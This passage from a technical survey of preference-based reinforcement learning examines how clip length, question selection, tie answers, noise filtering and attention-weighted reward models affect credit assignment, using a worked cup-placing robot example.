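This supports the formula but is weak evidence about human labellers. In the standard set-up, each policy update used 90,000 time steps, the equivalent of 45 pairs of full trajectories. That makes 9,000 pairs of 5-step clips or 1,125 pairs of 40-step clips. The simulated viewers also judged every pair 50 times, so that the algorithm could infer the difference in score from the share of votes. With 40-step clips, they had to give more than 56,000 answers in each of 100 updates. The experiment also favours short clips, because it held viewing time constant and ignored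 the time that people need to make sense of each new clip.

The simulated viewers also had an unusual advantage, because their estimate of the future was the reward the agent went on to collect in the rest of the trajectory. They could still be misled by luck, but not by mistaken beliefs about the robot. Knox and colleagues also used synthetic answers when they varied clip length from 1 to 20 transitions, so neither experiment can show the length at which people start to miss things.

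Clips did perform well against whole trajectories in *SP3O*'s other tests. On three robot tasks, at least one of three clip lengths (5, 20 or 50 steps) beat all three trajectory-based methods when episodes were longest. In another test, a language model learned to write less toxic text from a toxicity classifier's comparisons of either single sentences or whole continuations. As the continuations grew from 64 to 256 tokens, learning became faster with sentences but slower with whole continuations. Short pieces suit this task because a reader can usually recognise a toxic sentence on its own.

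### Dividing an episode into more segments

Du and colleagues studied how the number of segments affects learning when a person rates each one separately instead of comparing pairs. They split an episode of $H$ steps into $m$ equal segments and measured the agent's cumulative regret, the expected reward it loses over all its training episodes compared with the best policy. For thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, their bound on this loss contains the factor

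$$\exp\!\left(\frac{H r_{\max}}{2m}\right),$$

where $r_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward for one step. The exponential comes from the flat part of the logistic curve.

Liu and colleagues proved that, given enough episodes, every algorithm faces some task on which its loss is at least proportional to this exponential times $\sqrt{m}$. The product is easy to work out for $H = 100$ and $r_{\max} = 0.5$, the values that Du and colleagues used in their experiments:

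| Segments per episode | Steps per segment | $\sqrt{m}\,\exp(Hr_{\max}/2m)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 72 billion |
| 5 | 20 | 332 |
| 10 | 10 | 39 |
| 20 | 5 | 16 |
| 50 | 2 | 12 |
| 100 | 1 | 13 |

These figures show that nearly all the benefit comes from avoiding very long segments. Splitting five-step segments further helps little, because each rating stays about as random as before while the reward it covers gets smaller. The figures aren't forecasts, because an agent can't lose more reward than the task offers. In the experiments, which ran for 30,000 episodes, the loss fell rapidly as the number of segments grew.

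Using more segments also requires more ratings, since an episode split into 20 segments needs 20 ratings. If a person can give only a fixed number of ratings, using fewer segments per episode lets them rate more episodes. The average loss per episode is then proportional to $m\exp(Hr_{\max}/2m)$, and the best segment length in this example rises from two steps to four.

The result is quite different if people report the total reward of each segment. Liu and colleagues' bound for this case grows with the square root of $H$ times the number of episodes, and $m$ appears only inside a logarithm. No algorithm can do much better. More segments provide more observations, but each covers less behaviour, and the two effects cancel when estimating the value of a whole episode. The theory assumes that a long segment's total is noisy only because its individual rewards are, but a person asked for the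 total of a ten-minute video would probably make other errors too.

In a pairwise choice, the logistic curve applies to the difference between two clips. If one clip is better at every step, this difference grows in proportion to length, so answers soon become predictable as clips get longer. If good and bad steps come at random, the difference typically grows only with the square root of length. The curve therefore gives less reason to keep mixed-quality clips short than these results suggest, but longer clips still make it harder to tell which steps led to the answer.

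Segments can differ in length. A designer might prefer to cut a trajectory where one event ends and another begins, so that the reach and the drop fall into separate clips. But Liu and colleagues let the algorithm choose the cuts after seeing the trajectory and found that equal lengths gave the best guarantee, because the bound includes a term for each segment that grows exponentially with the segment's length. With $r_{\max} = 0.5$, cutting 40 steps into pieces of 5, 5, 5 and 25 instead of four pieces of 10 multiplies this part of the bound by about 21.

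The experiments by Liu and colleagues also favored segments of equal length, and very long segments did the most damage. But they say the preference for equal lengths may come from their method of analysis, and they leave open whether cuts based on the content could do better. Their raters understand every segment equally well, wherever the cut falls. With human raters, a cut can make a segment harder to understand, and avoiding this is probably the main reason to choose the cuts carefully.

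### Comparing whole trajectories

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* argues for comparing whole trajectories instead of shorter clips. Regret predicts people's choices between clips better than partial return does, so simulated answers should be based on regret, but calculating regret is extremely computationally demanding in tasks with continuous states and actions. For whole trajectories that begin and end in the same state, summed reward is a reasonable substitute, which largely avoids that calculation.

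This is a good reason to compare whole trajectories when the answers are simulated, but a weaker one when people give the answers. All the answers in that study were simulated, and the trajectories ranged from 100 steps in a small grid world to 5,760 in a task of controlling a patient's blood sugar.

The paper's method makes credit assignment on such long trajectories easier by starting from a hand-written reward function. Many steps then already have sensible rewards, and the comparisons only have to correct the mistakes. When the original reward ranks a pair wrongly, training tends to lower the rewards in the rejected trajectory and leave those in the preferred one unchanged. This works well if the original reward function gave bad behaviour too much reward. But if a person chose clip B and the original reward favoured A, training would lower the rewards for the reach and the drop and leave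 the reward for the knocked bottle unchanged.

Length also matters when people judge safety, because one unsafe state may be enough to make a whole segment unsafe. If 1% of steps are unsafe, independently of one another, then 78% of 25-step segments are safe, compared with 37% of 100-step segments and fewer than 1% of 500-step segments. The answer is hardest to predict, and therefore most informative, at about 69 steps. A "safe" answer means that every step in the segment was safe, but an "unsafe" answer doesn't show which steps were unsafe.

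A reward model that adds up the rewards for each step can match this rule only if the penalty for an unsafe step outweighs the most reward the rest of the clip could earn. Suppose each useful step adds 0.1 and a collision subtracts 5. Useful steps can't offset a collision in a 25-step clip, but they can in a 100-step clip, so a long clip with a collision may score higher than a safe one in which the robot does little. The penalty therefore has to grow with the length of the clips.

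### Shorter pieces that inherit an answer

Some methods try to get the benefits of both lengths by having a person judge long trajectories, then cutting them into shorter pieces that keep the original judgment. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) introduced one such method, T-REX (Trajectory-ranked Reward EXtrapolation). T-REX starts from demonstrations ranked from worst to best. To make a training example, it picks two demonstrations, takes a random piece of each, and labels the piece from the higher-ranked one as better. The reward model then learns from these pairs with the usual cross-entropy loss.

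In T-REX's robot experiments, 50-step pieces were taken from demonstrations 1,000 steps long. The smallest set had nine demonstrations, which make only 36 possible pairs, but T-REX produced 5,000 training pairs of pieces from them. Across robot tasks and Atari games, the resulting agents often scored more than twice as high as the best demonstration.

SURF, a later method, also lets shorter pieces inherit a label, even though nobody has judged those pieces. Suppose a person has said that clip B is better than clip A, and the program keeps only the first half of each. A's first half shows a clean reach, while B's shows a knocked bottle. Under the inherited label, B is still better, but a person who saw only these halves would almost certainly choose A.

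Training on the false label lowers the reward for reaching cleanly and raises the reward for knocking over the bottle. The original comparison also pushed these rewards the wrong way, but its label was true of the two clips. The label is also true of the second halves, since a correct placing is better than a drop. But if the program trains only on matching halves of A and B, then with unlimited answers it gives knocking over the bottle a reward of +0.5, twice the error from training on the whole clips.

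A clip is more likely to inherit the right label from its full trajectory when quality is consistent throughout. If every step's reward varies independently, 50-step clips from two 1,000-step trajectories rank the same way as the full trajectories only 57% of the time. For 50-step clips from 60-step trajectories, the figure is 87%. If one agent is better than the other at every point, almost any pair of clips will rank the same way as the full trajectories.

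The T-REX robot demonstrations were much closer to that last case. They came from a single agent at different stages of training, so a higher-ranked demonstration usually came from a more skilful agent, and its advantage probably showed in most of its pieces. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that cropping produces noisy labels that provide only weak supervision, but they accept the noise because cropping lets them train an expressive network on very few ranked demonstrations. They also report that T-REX tolerates a good deal of noise in the rankings themselves. Occasional mistakes by the person ranking may therefore do little harm, but a pair of crops can get the wrong label even when the person ranked the full demonstrations correctly. With mixed-quality clips, this can happen systematically. If the arm always knocks over the bottle early and places the cup late, the collision will get credit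 for the later success in every crop of the opening steps.

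## Choosing which pairs to show and which answers to trust

An agent produces far more pairs of clips than people can watch, so a program has to choose which ones to show them. A program may also choose which of their answers to train on. Both choices matter for pairs with offsetting flaws, because these tend to have similar total rewards and divided answers. Many selection rules rate pairs with similar totals as bad questions, and many filters count unexpected answers as mistakes.

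### Asking where the networks disagree

Christiano and colleagues chose pairs by how much their ensemble of three reward models disagreed:

1. Draw about ten times as many random pairs of segments as people will compare.
2. Let each reward model predict the probability that a person prefers the first segment.
3. Calculate the variance of the three predictions for each pair.
4. Show people the pairs with the highest variance.

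Suppose the three models give clip A (a clean reach, then a drop) probabilities of 0.12, 0.5 and 0.88 of beating clip B (a knocked bottle, then a correct placing). The variance is about 0.10. It is near zero for two nearly identical reaches, where all three predictions are close to 0.5, and for a flawless clip against a terrible one, where they are all close to 1. Of these three pairs, people would see A and B because the models' predictions vary most for that pair.

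Christiano and colleagues call this a crude approximation. Ideally, they would have chosen pairs by the expected value of the information in the answer. In some tasks, the rule did worse than picking pairs at random. A scripted teacher gave perfect answers in those tests, so the rule can't have done worse because its questions were confusing. Many later systems adopted the rule despite these results.

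Mu, Luan and colleagues (2024), in *S-EPOA*, which appeared at the IJCAI conference in 2025, argue that disagreement leads to questions people can't answer. Their proposition assumes that each model estimates a segment's total reward with an independent, normally distributed error, whose standard deviation $c$ is the same for every segment. If the true totals differ by $\Delta$, the variance of the predicted probability is approximately

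$$\mu(1-\mu)\Big(1-\frac{1}{t}\Big), \qquad \mu = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta/t}}, \qquad t = \sqrt{1+\tfrac{\pi}{4}c^2}.$$

With $c = 1$, the disagreement is 0.063 when the totals are equal, 0.055 when they differ by 1 and 0.022 when they differ by 3. It is highest for equal totals because the logistic curve is steepest there.

Mu and colleagues conclude that disagreement favours segments with similar behaviour, but their proof only covers segments with similar totals. It assumes independent errors, which fails for segments that are nearly identical. A model that overrates one reach will overrate its near-copy by almost the same amount, so the errors nearly cancel in the difference. If the errors had a correlation of 0.99, the variance at equal totals would fall from 0.063 to about 0.001. The proposition therefore describes pairs with offsetting flaws better than pairs that are alike. The paper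 illustrates a pair of similar clips that disagreement selected, but one example doesn't show how common such pairs are.

The paper's human test has a similar gap. Mu and colleagues themselves compared 1.5-second clips from four simulated walking and running tasks, with 60 pairs at each of three return differences. Their agreement with the true reward fell as the difference shrank from 500 to 100 to 10. But a 50-step clip in these tasks can earn at most 50, so the differences presumably refer to the full trajectories, and some clips may have misrepresented the trajectories they came from.

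The labellers also followed ranked rules. For the two-legged walker, they chose the robot that stood upright and considered speed only if that didn't settle it. Under this rule, an upright but slow robot beats a fast but falling one, so the test provides little evidence about how hard it is to weigh different flaws. It also doesn't separate pairs of similar segments from pairs whose different flaws offset each other.

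### Subtracting the person's uncertainty

In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) criticise volume removal, a rule that picks the question whose answer should eliminate the most candidate reward functions. The rule can favour questions that people can't answer. For example, a robot learning how fast to reach for a plate might ask whether someone prefers 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second. The question splits the possible speeds in half, but nobody can see the difference. They prove that showing the same trajectory twice achieves the best possible score under this rule.

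Their alternative is to maximise information gain. Let $\omega$ be the unknown weights in the person's reward function, $q$ the answer and $H$ the entropy, which is 1 bit for a fair coin toss and 0 for a certain outcome. The information gained from a question is

$$I = H(q) - \mathbb{E}_\omega\big[H(q \mid \omega)\big].$$

The first term is the robot's uncertainty about the answer. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the robot knew the person's reward function, so it measures the person's indecision. A good question has an answer that the robot can't predict but the person can give easily.

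For example, suppose the cup robot has learned that a clean reach and a correct placing are worth 2 points each. It has also learned that one flaw subtracts 5 points and the other subtracts 2, but not which is which, and it assigns equal probability to both possibilities.

| Question | Robot's uncertainty | Person's uncertainty | Information gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clip A or clip B? | 1 bit | 0.28 bits | 0.72 bits |
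| Two nearly identical reaches | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| A flawless clip or one with both flaws? | about 0 | about 0 | 0 |

The question in the first row is easy for the person, even though both clips are flawed. A and B differ by 3 points whichever flaw is worse, so the person picks the better clip 95% of the time. Volume removal would rate this question no higher than the one about identical reaches, which the person answers at random. If the flaws lowered the clips' scores by 3 and 2 points instead, the person would pick the better clip only 73% of the time, and the information would fall to 0.16 bits.

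Information gain can therefore still select mixed-quality clips, favouring those about which the person probably has a firm view that the robot has yet to learn. But it calculates the person's indecision from the assumed choice formula, which has no term for a viewer who misses the bottle or finds two flaws tiring to weigh. Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that their approach is only as good as this model of the person. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) adds a separate weight for how much attention a person pays to each feature in each question, but the robot sets these weights before asking, so they are still an assumption about the person.

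A user study compared questions chosen by information gain with questions chosen by volume removal. In the study, 15 people answered questions about two simulated tasks, and 12 people answered questions about a real robot arm. Participants first ranked the features to make their answers more consistent. For each task, they then answered 15 questions chosen by each rule, in random order. They rated the information-gain questions as easier in all three tasks, and in the two simulations they also preferred the behaviour the robot learned from those questions. The study didn't test ensemble disagreement, which also gives identical clips a score of zero, so it doesn't show that information gain works better than that rule.

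In an extension especially relevant to credit assignment, Bıyık and colleagues subtract a penalty from each question's information, and one version of the penalty is smaller for pairs that differ mainly in a single feature. If the features are counts of events, A and B differ equally in all four and get no reduction. Clip A and a clip in which the arm reaches cleanly and holds still differ only in the drop, so they get the full reduction, and the answer clearly concerns the drop. Bıyık and colleagues used this penalty to test when a robot should stop asking questions, not whether single-feature questions teach it faster.

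### Looking for pairs that people can tell apart

*S-EPOA* tries to find pairs with a clear difference in performance. Before asking any questions, it trains a policy that takes a code $z$, called a skill, as an extra input, and rewards the policy for behaving recognisably differently under each code. A second network, $R(z)$, estimates the total reward that each skill earns according to the current reward model. The score for a pair of clips from skills $z_0$ and $z_1$ is

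$$\big(1 + |R(z_0) - R(z_1)|\big)\big(1 + \text{Var}(\hat P)\big),$$

where the second bracket contains the ensemble's disagreement, and the program rescales both quantities to between 0 and 1. Scores run from 1 to 4. Two skills with the same estimated return can score at most 2, however much the models disagree, while a pair that is halfway up both scales scores 2.25.

The main experiments used a scripted teacher that answered at random when two full trajectories had similar returns. *S-EPOA* beat four earlier methods, including *PEBBLE*, in most of seven simulated tasks. At the highest error setting, the teacher could tell apart 46% of the pairs *S-EPOA* chose on the running walker, compared with 24% of those chosen by disagreement. The gap was smaller on a four-legged running task, at 29% compared with 25%.

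*S-EPOA* also learned faster from a perfect teacher, which suggests that its success did not come only from getting fewer wrong answers. Varied clips from the skill pretraining probably helped, since Mu and colleagues found that pretraining alone improved results considerably. In a small human trial, the researchers' own answers matched the true reward more often on pairs that it had chosen.

*CLARIFY*, by some of the same researchers, works with a fixed set of recorded trajectories. One of its objectives, described earlier, places hard-to-compare segments close together on a learned map. A second objective takes two answered questions at a time. It pulls the two preferred segments together, does the same with the two rejected ones, and pushes preferred and rejected segments apart, which sorts the map roughly by quality.

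To choose questions, *CLARIFY* estimates how often pairs at each distance on the map have received a clear answer. It favours distances where clear answers outnumber unclear ones, then picks the pairs with the most disagreement from those that remain. Mu and colleagues tested it with a scripted teacher that skipped pairs with similar totals. The table compares it with a plain reward model and with OPRL, which selects by disagreement, on three robot-arm tasks:

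| Task | Plain model: clear pairs / success | OPRL: clear pairs / success | *CLARIFY*: clear pairs / success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turning a dial | 47% / 14% | 32% / 57% | 76% / 78% |
| Hammering | 50% / 0.1% | 13% / 15% | 63% / 27% |
| Sweeping an object | 37% / 23% | 26% / 61% | 69% / 68% |

OPRL's low share of clear pairs supports the claim that choosing pairs by disagreement tends to select segments with similar totals. OPRL still did far better than the plain model, even though the teacher skipped more of its questions. The pairs the teacher did answer must have been much more useful, unless another difference between the methods explains the gap. *CLARIFY* had the best result in all nine tasks at this setting, though an agent with the true reward succeeded at hammering 72% of the time.

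Choosing only the very clearest pairs cut success from 78% to 61% on the dial task and from 68% to 49% on the sweeping task. Mu and colleagues suspect that the chosen pairs were too similar to one another. Another possible reason is that the reward model could already predict many of the answers.

*CLARIFY* also reports a test in which people answered questions about a walking robot, 100 in each of three runs per method. Its method reached an average return of 421, compared with 266 for OPRL, and 87% of the answers agreed with the true reward, compared with 67% for OPRL. As in *S-EPOA*, the labellers were the researchers themselves and followed ranked rules. On the dial task, for instance, they judged how accurately the arm reached the dial, and considered the gripper only if the reaches were equally good. Such a rule makes many pairs with offsetting flaws easy to judge because it sets beforehand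 which flaw matters more.

### What a preference for clear gaps leaves out

The cup robot shows what a reward model can miss when people see only pairs with clearly different totals. We can add clip C, which has a clean reach and a correct placing, and clip D, which has a knocked bottle and a drop. With the true rewards used earlier, C totals 4, B 0, A −1 and D −5. A rule requiring a gap of at least 2 rejects two nearly identical reaches, as intended. Of the six possible pairs among these four clips, it rejects only the pair A and B.

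If people always pick the better clip, the other five answers show that a clean reach beats a knocked bottle and that a correct placing beats a drop. They don't show which difference is larger, and repeating the same comparisons wouldn't help. A reward model could fit all five answers by valuing the first difference at 10 points and the second at 1, when the true values are 4 and 5.

Ranking two clips wrongly does little harm when they are almost equally good, which is a reasonable defence of the rule. Here the loss is 1 point. But the agent will use the same rewards in other situations. With the mistaken model, it would accept three drops to avoid knocking over one bottle, a net loss of 11 points.

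The program also has to estimate the gap with a reward model that may be wrong. In the earlier example, one flaw subtracts 5 points and the other 2. If the robot's reward model treats either flaw as equally likely to be the worse one, its average estimate for each is 3.5 points. It then predicts no gap between A and B, although the true gap is 3. A rule based only on predicted gaps would put this question last, while information gain puts it first. When a reward model wrongly treats two flaws as equal, a rule based on predicted gaps avoids the comparison that would correct it.

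*S-EPOA* is less strict than this, since disagreement can still raise a pair's score. It also measures the gap between the average returns of skills, so it can choose two clips with equal totals if they come from skills that usually perform differently. *CLARIFY*'s choice of pairs depends heavily on who answers. The scripted teacher skips every pair with similar totals, but a person who confidently picks B over A would push the two clips apart on the map and make similar questions more likely.

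Other methods look for visible differences. *SENIOR* (2025) favors pairs in which the robot's motion clearly differs. *SPEAR* (2026), which uses a vision-language model to label the clips, multiplies a pair's expected information by the predicted chance that the model can tell the clips apart. Rules like these should reject two nearly identical reaches and keep A and B, which is closer to what a designer would want, but they don't make it easier to decide between a dropped cup and a fallen bottle.

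None of these experiments reports separate results for pairs of similar segments and pairs whose segments have offsetting flaws, so the loss of information is inferred from the selection rules. Nobody has measured how much this loss harms a trained policy.

### "About equal" and "can't tell"

People who can't choose need some other answer. Bıyık and colleagues add an "about equal" option with a threshold $\delta$, the smallest difference in reward that a person tends to notice. If the totals are $R_1$ and $R_2$, then

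$$P(1) = \frac{1}{1+e^{\delta + R_2 - R_1}}, \qquad P(\text{equal}) = (e^{2\delta}-1)\,P(1)\,P(2),$$

and $P(2)$ has the same form as $P(1)$ with the totals swapped. With $\delta = 1$, their setting, people call identical clips equal 46% of the time. For A and B, whose true totals differ by 1, the figure is 38%. The formula still depends only on the gap, so it treats a pair with offsetting flaws almost exactly like a pair of copies. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) describes two older tie models from statistics, both of which make ties likely when the difference in reward is small.

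How much the reward model learns from an "about equal" answer depends on the pair, though. It learns almost nothing if the segments show two identical reaches. For A and B, the answer means that the difference between reaching cleanly and knocking over the bottle matters about as much as the difference between placing and dropping the cup, which the five clear comparisons could never establish. In simulations, Bıyık and colleagues found that training on "about equal" answers instead of discarding them improved learning in three of four environments.

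This only works if people mean that the clips are equally good, not that the choice is too hard. Systems also differ in how they treat the same hesitation when two totals are close. *CLARIFY* drops the pair, while LiRE, one of its baselines, records a tie. There is little human evidence on which is better. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) had no human-labelled dataset with ties to test on.

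### Filtering out suspect answers

Some methods accept every question and look for mistakes in the answers. Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RIME*, rely on the observation that neural networks tend to learn general patterns before they memorise errors. An answer that the reward model finds very surprising is therefore more likely to be wrong. For a clear choice, *RIME* measures surprise as $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the person's answer, and sorts the answers into three groups:

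- It trains on answers whose surprise is below a lower threshold, which changes during training.
- It reverses answers whose surprise is above $3\ln 10 \approx 6.9$, which means that the model gave them a probability below one in a thousand.
- It leaves out everything in between.

The lower threshold comes from a theorem. If the model's loss on every correct answer is at most $\rho$, it gives each correct answer a probability of at least $e^{-\rho}$. The reverse of a correct answer then has a surprise of at least $-\ln(1-e^{-\rho})$. With $\rho = 0.1$, correct answers have a surprise of at most 0.1 and wrong ones at least 2.35, so any threshold between those values separates them. But when the model rates two clips equally, either answer has a surprise of 0.69, and no threshold can separate correct answers from wrong ones.

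*RIME* also tolerates more surprise in an answer early in training, when the model has learned little. Cheng and colleagues report that the lower threshold settled at 0.97 on a walking task and 0.71 on a button-pressing task. At those values, the filter leaves out answers to which the model gave a probability below 38% on the walking task and below 49% on the button-pressing task, where this excludes almost every answer that contradicts the model's prediction.

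This filtering can discard correct answers about mixed pairs. Suppose people pick B over A 73% of the time, and the reward model predicts exactly that rate. An answer in favour of A then has a surprise of 1.31, which is above both thresholds. The filter removes all the answers for A and keeps all those for B. Further training then raises the probability the model assigns to B, because the remaining answers no longer show that the choice was close. If the split came from two groups of people with different priorities, the filter would remove the minority's view from the data.

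The filter can also discard an answer that would correct the reward model's mistake. In the earlier worked example, one answer led the model to reward knocking over a bottle. The next answer, which preferred the flawless clip C to B, corrected this, but the model had given that answer a probability of only 0.27. *RIME* would have discarded it at either of the final thresholds. *RIME* is much less likely to reverse an answer about a pair with offsetting flaws, because the model would have to predict a gap of about 6.9 between the totals.

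*RIME* works well against the errors it was designed to handle. Its designers tested it on six tasks with a scripted teacher that reversed up to 30% of its answers at random. Averaged over five error rates, agents trained with *RIME* succeeded at pressing a button 86% of the time, compared with 50% for *PEBBLE*, though the two methods did equally well on one running task. The lower threshold mattered most when errors were common. At an error rate of 30%, removing it cut success at pressing the button from 80% to 35%.

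In another test, five students with no background in robotics each gave 100 answers to teach a simulated robot to do backflips. *RIME* clearly outperformed *PEBBLE*. Nearly 40% of the students' answers disagreed with a reward function that experts had written by hand, and Cheng and colleagues count these as errors. Some students may have been judging by a different standard rather than making mistakes, since OpenAI's hand-written backflip reward had produced a less elegant flip than human comparisons did.

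*From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* reports even higher figures for two datasets of human judgements about a robot hand turning a pen, where 60% and 55% of the answers contradicted the true reward. The paper calls this noise, but purely random answers would be wrong only about half the time. Unless the excess is due to chance, people were consistently judging by something that the reward leaves out.

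Errors that depend on what the clips show are much harder to filter than random reversals because they follow a pattern that the reward model can learn. A viewer who always misses the bottle makes this kind of error. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) simulates such errors with teachers who, for instance, overlook small but important details. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) describes a similar problem in language-model data, where people disagree more about complex or ambiguous prompts but most filtering methods assume uniform error rates. Cheng and colleagues themselves say that the difference between simulated and human errors needs more study.

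A gentler option is to ask again when an answer is surprising. *Preference VLM* (2025) applies thresholds like *RIME*'s to labels from a vision-language model, but sends people a sample of the answers in the middle group, as large as the budget allows. A person may then judge a close comparison between two flawed clips before the system discards it.

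## Inferring which moments decided a choice

Better questions and more reliable answers don't solve the credit assignment problem, because the standard model still uses a preference for clip B to change the predicted reward of every step by the same amount ("What one choice teaches the network about each step").

Several methods still collect a single answer per comparison but change the model so that steps can count unequally. A single answer does not identify which steps mattered, so each method infers this from a pattern across many answers, the behaviour of the environment, or a demonstration of the task. How well a method handles mixed-quality segments depends largely on whether its source reliably indicates what people care about.

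### Judgements that depend on what came before

A sum of independent step rewards can't represent some judgements, such as the view that a dropped cup doesn't matter if the arm later picks it up and places it.

Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, deal with this by giving the reward model a memory. The total for a trajectory is still a sum,

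$$G = \sum_t R(s_t, a_t, h_{t+1}), \qquad h_{t+1} = \delta(h_t, s_t, a_t),$$

but each reward now depends on $h$, a short list of numbers that the network updates at every step. Training determines what the network stores there. The design comes from multiple-instance learning, a branch of machine learning in which each label applies to a whole bag of items and the model has to infer a value for each item. Here the bag is a trajectory and the items are its steps.

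For the cup robot, the memory could record a drop, and the model could then restore the 3 lost points when the robot later placed the cup. The model could also represent the strict rule that Ren and Xie considered, under which an attempt is good only if every step succeeds, by giving a single reward at the end if the memory contained no failure.

Early and colleagues tested five tasks in which the observation leaves out something that affects the reward. In one, a treasure gives no reward until the agent has collected a key, but the reward model's input includes only the agent's position. The mean squared error in the predicted total reward was 7.8 for a model without memory and between 0.4 and 0.5 for three models with memory. The agents also received the model's memory as an extra observation, because their position alone didn't show whether they had the key. In a harder task, a spacecraft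 had to land, wait on the pad, take off again and hover. Agents trained with the best of the three memory designs did better than agents that had the true reward and the true hidden information.

Another design predicted only the total, then calculated each step's reward as the change in the predicted total from before the step to after it. It predicted totals on the key task better than any other model, but its step rewards were about as inaccurate as those of the model without memory. A model can therefore predict the overall judgement well and still assign credit poorly.

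Memory also gives the network more ways to fit the same answer. A network that remembers the whole clip can assign the entire total to the last step and zero to every other step. So memory can correct a wrong assumption about how people judge, but it doesn't identify the moment that decided a choice. The models in these experiments were also trained on the exact total for each trajectory, supplied by a known reward function, which gives much more information than a choice. Early and colleagues leave human labels to future work.

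### Weights learned from the choices themselves

Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, combine memory with unequal weights. Their reward model is a transformer, the type of network that large language models use, and it scores a clip of $H$ steps by a weighted sum:

$$\hat{R}(\sigma) = \sum_{t=1}^{H} w_t\, \hat{r}_t, \qquad w_t = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{i=1}^{H} \operatorname{softmax}\big(\langle \mathbf{q}_i, \mathbf{k}_{1}\rangle, \dots, \langle \mathbf{q}_i, \mathbf{k}_{H}\rangle\big)_t.$$

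The reward $\hat{r}_t$ depends on the clip up to step $t$, and the weight $w_t$ depends on the whole clip. The network computes the vectors $\mathbf{q}_i$ and $\mathbf{k}_t$ from the steps, and the softmax turns their products into attention weights, which are positive numbers that add up to one and control how much each step contributes to the output. The choice probability is the usual logistic function of the difference between the two clips' scores.

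If the network gave the person's choice probability $P$, the push on each step's reward is now $(1-P)\,w_t$ instead of $1-P$, so a step with a larger weight gets more of the credit or blame.

Kim and colleagues motivate the weights with psychological evidence that people are highly sensitive to remarkable moments. This supports allowing unequal weights but doesn't determine which steps should have large ones. The network learns the weights from the same choices, through the same loss, so information about which steps matter can only come from patterns across many comparisons.

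A simplified version shows how a choice changes the weights. Suppose each step has its own adjustable score $u_t$, and a softmax of these scores gives the weights. Then

$$\frac{\partial \hat{R}}{\partial u_t} = w_t\,(\hat{r}_t - \hat{R}).$$

In the preferred clip, training moves weight towards steps whose predicted reward is already above the clip's weighted average. In the rejected clip, it moves weight towards steps below that clip's average. If the network already predicts a higher reward for placing the cup than for knocking over the bottle, a choice of clip B correctly moves weight to placing the cup. But if it predicts a higher reward for knocking over the bottle, the same choice moves weight to that step and makes the error worse, and other comparisons then have to correct it.

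The answers also leave open how to divide a step's contribution between its weight and its reward, since the loss depends only on their product. Both of these solutions give clip B the correct contributions of −2 and +2:

| Event in clip B | Weight | Reward | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knocked bottle, first solution | 0.5 | −4 | −2 |
| Correct placing, first solution | 0.5 | +4 | +2 |
| Knocked bottle, second solution | 0.8 | −2.5 | −2 |
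| Correct placing, second solution | 0.2 | +10 | +2 |

The difference matters because Kim and colleagues train the agent using only the rewards, not the weights. Under the first solution, the agent would accept at most one knocked bottle per placed cup. Under the second, it would accept up to four, even though the network gives the bottle more weight. Comparisons with other clips can narrow down the possible solutions, but an event with a large weight doesn't necessarily influence the agent much.

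The method did well with human answers. Kim and colleagues labelled between 100 and 1,000 pairs per dataset themselves, then trained policies on recorded data. The table gives average scores, on a scale where 100 is expert performance for the mazes and the walking tasks, and as success rates for the robot arm:

| Tasks | True reward | Standard reward model | Model with memory, equal weights | Preference Transformer |
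|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four mazes | 59 | 20 | 24 | 49 |
| Four walking and hopping datasets | 84 | 62 | 71 | 84 |
| Four robot-arm datasets | 79 | 73 | 69 | 75 |

The model with memory used Early and colleagues' recurrent network, adapted to comparisons. Memory alone helped little in the mazes, so the improvement may come from the weights, but it may also come from the change from a recurrent network to a transformer. Memory mattered in another test, where a one-legged robot learned to do a double backflip from 300 comparisons. A reward model without memory failed at this because it couldn't count rotations.

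The maze and walking results warrant caution for two reasons. *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* cites evidence that agents can score well on this benchmark even with incorrect rewards. *Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) reports, based on discussions with Kim's team, that the answers for at least one walking dataset came from a single person following rules planned in advance. In later tests by Taranovic and colleagues on ten robot-arm tasks, Preference Transformer succeeded 73.5% of the time after 500 comparisons, compared with 70.7% for a standard method without attention weights.

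Kim and colleagues plotted the weights for a successful and a failed maze clip. The weights rose sharply when the robot turned towards the goal and when it flipped over. A person might plausibly react to either moment, but people would notice a robot flipping over whether or not it affected their choice. *PrefMMT* (2024), a later transformer that handles states and actions separately, relies on similar plots.

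The most striking moment in a clip may not have decided the choice, because which moments matter depends on both clips. Suppose the arm smashes the bottle in both clips but places the cup in only one. The smash is the most dramatic event in each clip, but it can't explain why the person preferred one to the other. Preference Transformer calculates the weights for each clip separately, so the weights can peak at the smash in both.

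### Credit for states that predict the future

Verma and Metcalf take their extra information from the environment. Their method, Hindsight PRIOR, trains a transformer as a world model to predict the next state from the preceding states and actions. They hypothesise that the states most useful for this prediction also summarise the clip best, and are therefore the ones a person would attend to when judging it.

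Let $\alpha_t$ be the attention that the world model gives to step $t$ when it predicts the end of the clip. The method multiplies the clip's predicted total $\hat{G}$ by $\alpha_t$ to get a target for each step's reward, then adds a penalty for missing the target:

$$L = L_{\text{choices}} + \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{k}\sum_{t=1}^{k}\big(\hat{r}_t - \alpha_t \hat{G}\big)^2.$$

The first term is the usual cross-entropy loss, $k$ is the number of steps, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

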